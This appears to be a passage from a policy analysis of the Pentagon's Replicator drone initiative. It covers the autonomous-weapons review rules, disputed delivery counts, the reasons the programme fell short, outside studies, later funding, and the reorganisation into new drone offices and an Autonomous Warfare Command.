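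Nobody outside the government knows how many Replicator systems needed the review. When DefenseScoop asked Horowitz about the reviews in the summer of 2023, he would not discuss particular weapons. He said only that there were "lots of conversations" about different systems, and that the directive's new working group served as a clearing house for developers unsure whether the rules applied to them. In 2019 a spokesperson had said that no weapon had yet required the review. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

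The clearest official explanation came in February 2024 from Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director, in DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024). She said INDOPACOM was still refining its plans for using the systems, and those plans might depend on a level of autonomy that engineers had not yet built. If the directive then applied, DIU would bring in the Pentagon's policy office, speed up the review and make sure the right checks were in place.

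This was a sensible way to avoid a long wait at the end, but it also meant that officials could select a weapon before anyone knew how autonomous it would be. If a later software update made a drone subject to the review, the department would already have committed money and set a public deadline, and a reviewer would find it awkward to say no.

Replicator's two leaders also had power over the review. Grady was one of the reviewing officials, and Hicks could grant the waiver. There is no evidence that Hicks granted one for a Replicator system, or that Grady approved a system too easily. But the directive relies on senior officials to delay a weapon when they have doubts, and two of the most important of those officials had promised to deliver thousands of systems by August 2025.

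## What Replicator delivered and how outsiders judged it

On 19 October 2023, less than two months after the launch, a House subcommittee asked three outside analysts whether Replicator could work (House Armed Services Committee, *Can It Work?*, 2024). William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute liked the idea but thought the odds were "pretty much stacked against success". He estimated that the Pentagon takes almost eight years to decide on a major programme and find money for it, then about eleven more to field anything. Congress had created faster routes, such as "other transactions", contracts that avoid many of the usual rules, but older bureaucratic requirements had returned. He predicted that Replicator would fail unless it operated outside the normal acquisition and budget system.

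Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought Replicator addressed the wrong problem. China would be fighting close to home and could put out targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them, so he saw little point in trying to match China's numbers. He wanted drones that commanders could combine in ways Chinese planners wouldn't expect. That would take software to link many kinds of drones to each other and to a common control system, and he didn't think the Pentagon was working on this. He added that Directive 3000.09 made this harder because the control system had to give commanders a chance to decide on lethal force.

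Paul Scharre was the most supportive of the three. He called Replicator necessary but said the Pentagon should have done it a decade earlier. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, also wanted it to work, though he worried that it would take money from long-range missiles. If the Secretary of Defense could push only one thing through in 18 months, Gallagher would have chosen the missiles.

### The second round and Replicator 2

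Hicks approved a second set of systems in the summer of 2024. By then, the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, according to Albon (2024), *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*. In November it named some of the new systems, including Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, both small reconnaissance drones.

This round put more weight on the software that Clark had asked for. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon chose seven companies to provide it. Hicks also began requiring whoever nominated a system to find the money for it, except in the case of software. Hicks and Sherman say this change was meant to give the services more of a stake in the result.

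Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced Replicator 2 in September 2024, the month after Horowitz left. Its purpose was to protect important bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. The Pentagon planned to request its funding in the fiscal 2026 budget (Albon 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*), so the next administration would do most of the buying. The first purchase came in January 2026.

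### How many systems arrived?

The Pentagon has never published a count of Replicator deliveries. The usual figure is "hundreds", and one man is the source of most of the public evidence for it.

T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until about June 2025, spoke at the Brookings Institution on 21 August, a week before the deadline. He said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left, and that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". He considered this "sort of mission accomplished" (transcript, Brookings, *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025).

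The Congressional Research Service then reported that, according to one former official, the department had fielded "only hundreds" by summer 2025. It linked to the Brookings event, but its summary left out the thousands on contract and dated the count to the deadline instead of Allen's departure. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* and a Washington Times (2025) investigation that November both cited the Congressional Research Service for the figure. The three reports largely repeat one remark, so they add little independent support for it.

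There is a little other evidence for the figure. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* attributed it to "several current and former defense officials", but named only Allen. The Washington Times spoke to a dozen people, including officials and executives who had worked on Replicator, and also concluded that the initiative had probably delivered only hundreds.

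Replicator almost certainly missed its target, probably by a wide margin. The first systems reached units in May 2024, and DIU and the services had delivered fewer than 1,000 by the time Allen left roughly a year later. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, they needed to deliver over 1,000 more in the remaining three months at most, or at least four times the earlier average rate. Production does speed up, so this was possible but unlikely.

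Hicks and Sherman say the initiative was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. They don't know whether it met the deadline, but suggest it may have reached the goal in the months afterwards. That is plausible with thousands of systems on contract, but no later count has appeared to confirm it.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) carried a Pentagon announcement of deliveries to Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. More than 24,000 of the items were counter-drone systems, and the rest included some 1,300 attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The total is not a count of Replicator deliveries, though it could easily be mistaken for one. The Pentagon credited the deliveries to an office it had created that summer, and Replicator 1's main customer was in the Pacific.

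### Were they the right systems?

The Pentagon's inspector general investigated whether the first batch met INDOPACOM's needs, which is arguably more important than the count. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) is classified in full, with no redacted version available. The Congressional Research Service still described the investigation as ongoing in January 2026, four months after it had finished. The service also asked whether the drones had enough range for the Pacific and could cope with the weather there, but neither question has been answered publicly.

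Allen gave the best public evidence that the equipment was useful. He described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over and then received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator. In exercises, the commander found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour telling the Replicator office what still needed fixing. Allen also thought land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered. His evidence covers only one brigade, which he had supplied himself, though he volunteered the unflattering details too.

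Price is a more serious problem, at least for Horowitz's idea of precise mass. Responsible Statecraft contrasts the Switchblade 600, which costs well over $100,000, with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. That comparison is unfair, since a $300 drone can't do much in a theatre thousands of miles wide. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former deputy director, made a fairer comparison at Brookings. She said American drones were costing around $150,000 to $200,000, when the aim should be $10,000 to $50,000. She welcomed a newer project to copy the Iranian Shahed, the drone Horowitz uses to illustrate his argument.

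### Why it fell short

The most damaging explanation appeared in the Wall Street Journal in September 2025. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers required. Officials had picked some that were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and had struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones.

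Kumar had already conceded part of this, telling the Brookings audience that DIU had knowingly bet on novel systems, some of which wouldn't be ready in two years, because new firms needed orders to build up their factories. The bet may succeed later, but it took resources from drones that were ready to deliver. In 2023 she had thought mainly about hardware, but "the real challenge ended up being on the software side". Allen said his team spent about six months gathering the department's scattered data in a few places before the developers could get far.

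Clark's forecast about software therefore holds up well. The software was still causing problems in the summer of 2025, when a glitch made two drone boats collide in a test off California. DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which also had a contract to supply Replicator's software. Kumar regarded blowing up some boats as a normal part of testing. She is right, but Replicator was due to finish that August. Clark's larger claim, that mass is the wrong answer to China, remains untested.

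Hicks and Sherman emphasise late budgets. Besides the delay in 2024, Congress never passed a regular defence budget for 2025, so the Pentagon spent the year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely carries over the previous year's funding. This surely hurt, since the 2025 request was the first to include money for Replicator. The defence is awkward, though, because Hicks was still saying in January 2025, long after the 2024 delay, that the initiative was on track. Kumar said her team hadn't thought money was the constraint.

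The Washington Times collected several other explanations, mostly from people it didn't name:

- Some industry sources blamed acquisition rules that made it hard to get from a contract to a delivery in time.
- Others blamed DIU for favouring new companies that had only prototypes to offer.
- A senior industry figure described friction with the military services, some of which disliked DIU but had to contribute to its project.
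- A former defence official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it came from the Biden years.

All of these people had interests to protect. Established contractors lose business when DIU prefers start-ups, and a former official told the paper the opposite, that the big contractors often can't increase production quickly while firms backed by venture capital can. The complaint about acquisition rules matches Greenwalt's prediction. Replicator was only a partial test of that prediction, because DIU used faster contracting methods and Congress gave it some flexible money. But Replicator always depended on the annual budget and on the services' willingness to buy.

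The claim about politics is harder to assess. Another former official said that DIU had to buy drones itself during the transition because the services were buying fewer. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Replicator to Congress in June 2025. The new administration also took office only seven months before the deadline, so if deliveries were already low by then, it wasn't the cause.

The best-supported explanation is that the systems and software were immature, since the critics and one of the initiative's leaders agree on this. The other problems probably made things worse, but nobody has published the contract and delivery dates needed to tell by how much.

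### The Harvard study

The most systematic outside study is *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a Harvard Kennedy School master's project by Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025). They interviewed 29 people from Congress, the Pentagon, the military, industry and academia, and compared Replicator with earlier attempts to buy weapons quickly, to find out whether the Pentagon could use the process again.

They found four main challenges: moving money between accounts, resistance and poor coordination among the services, maintaining the hardware and software, and a lack of places to test. Five things had helped: senior leaders were involved, requirements were simple, the purchases had a narrow focus, budgeting and contracting were flexible, and officials tolerated more risk than usual.

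Their six recommendations were for DIU to:

1. coordinate earlier with the Joint Staff and the services
2. get technical feedback from users to developers faster
3. keep a dedicated budget for Replicator
4. spread knowledge of acquisition and technology across the department
5. use automated budgeting tools that offices can share
6. reform the group through which it coordinates the Pentagon's many innovation offices.

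The third, a dedicated budget, would have changed Replicator the most, since Hicks had deliberately worked without separate funding. It would have made DIU less dependent on reprogramming and on the services' goodwill, but it might also have let the services treat the drones as someone else's responsibility.

The study was not fully independent. Harteveldt had worked for DIU's deputy director the previous summer, and the students thanked Kumar and the DIU team for their support. They were also writing too early to judge the outcome. In their summary, they report DIU's assurance that it was on track to deliver the planned quantity. In their introduction, they write that the only public update was an official's mention of "hundreds" of Switchblades. That may be a garbled version of Allen's remark. If it was a separate statement about Switchblades alone, the total would have been somewhat higher.

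William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft and favours a more restrained foreign policy, thought all this missed the point. He called the delays "totally predictable" and asked how the Pentagon would test new technology before buying it in bulk, and what strategy it would serve. The Harvard students set aside the wider risks of autonomous weapons, so their work doesn't address his questions.

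### The case for Replicator

Replicator's defenders point to later developments. Asked about its status in December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of INDOPACOM, replied "It's alive," a line from the film *Young Frankenstein*. He said his forces were exercising with the systems and had made greater progress in recent months. Hegseth had testified in June that Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. Hegseth's statement doesn't contradict Allen's, because the program could have made such strides with only hundreds of systems delivered.

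The funding that followed is more persuasive evidence. In July 2025 Congress passed a large spending package that included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, partly to prevent delays in delivering them. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of capability that Replicator 1 had bought. Horowitz, by then out of government, and his colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations found at least $7.7 billion in the law for precise mass, nearly eight times Replicator's planned two-year budget.

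Horowitz had advised on Replicator's feasibility, so he is assessing a project he took part in. His assessment also measures intentions. The billions of dollars don't show whether the military is changing how it trains and organises, which his theory of adoption capacity also requires.

It is also hard to tell how much of the money was due to Replicator. Senator Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, cited it by name in calling for spending of $5 billion a year, so it had some influence. But the war in Ukraine was pushing militaries towards cheap drones anyway. The Pentagon denied that Replicator was a model for Hegseth's acquisition reforms, telling The Washington Times (2025) that it was "one of many case studies" in how the department used to go around its own system. The administration has obvious reasons not to credit its predecessor, and Hicks has reasons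 to claim the credit.

### Where the work went

Hegseth split Replicator in two. In August 2025 he created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead the work of countering small drones, and gave it Replicator 2's resources. The Pentagon confirmed in November that Replicator 1 had gone to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. Some insiders worried that the move would make Replicator less accessible to the rest of the military. Others thought special operators were good at adopting new equipment, and said DIU had always meant to hand the project over.

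Both bodies came under one office in the summer of 2026. The Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems answers to the deputy secretary and oversees nearly all the department's drone programmes except the largest, according to Scanlon (2026), *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. It can approve programmes, order the services to shift money between them and stop a system from reaching the field. DIU had to persuade the services to do much of this. The budget request for autonomous drones was $53.6 billion, more than a hundred times what Replicator planned to spend in a year.

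More power over buying won't by itself fix unreliable drones or unfinished software. Scanlon also noted that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30. The office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, which makes Hartung's question about testing more pressing.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be run by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would combine buying drones with using them, and that the services would create new career paths for drone operators. These are the organisational changes that Horowitz's theory calls for. Owen West links the command to Replicator's successors, since he leads both the team setting it up and the portfolio manager's office. But Hegseth presented the command as a response to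 recent advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, not as a continuation of Replicator.

The command does not exist yet. A 30 November memo set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing its first commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, and West and his deputy were to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.
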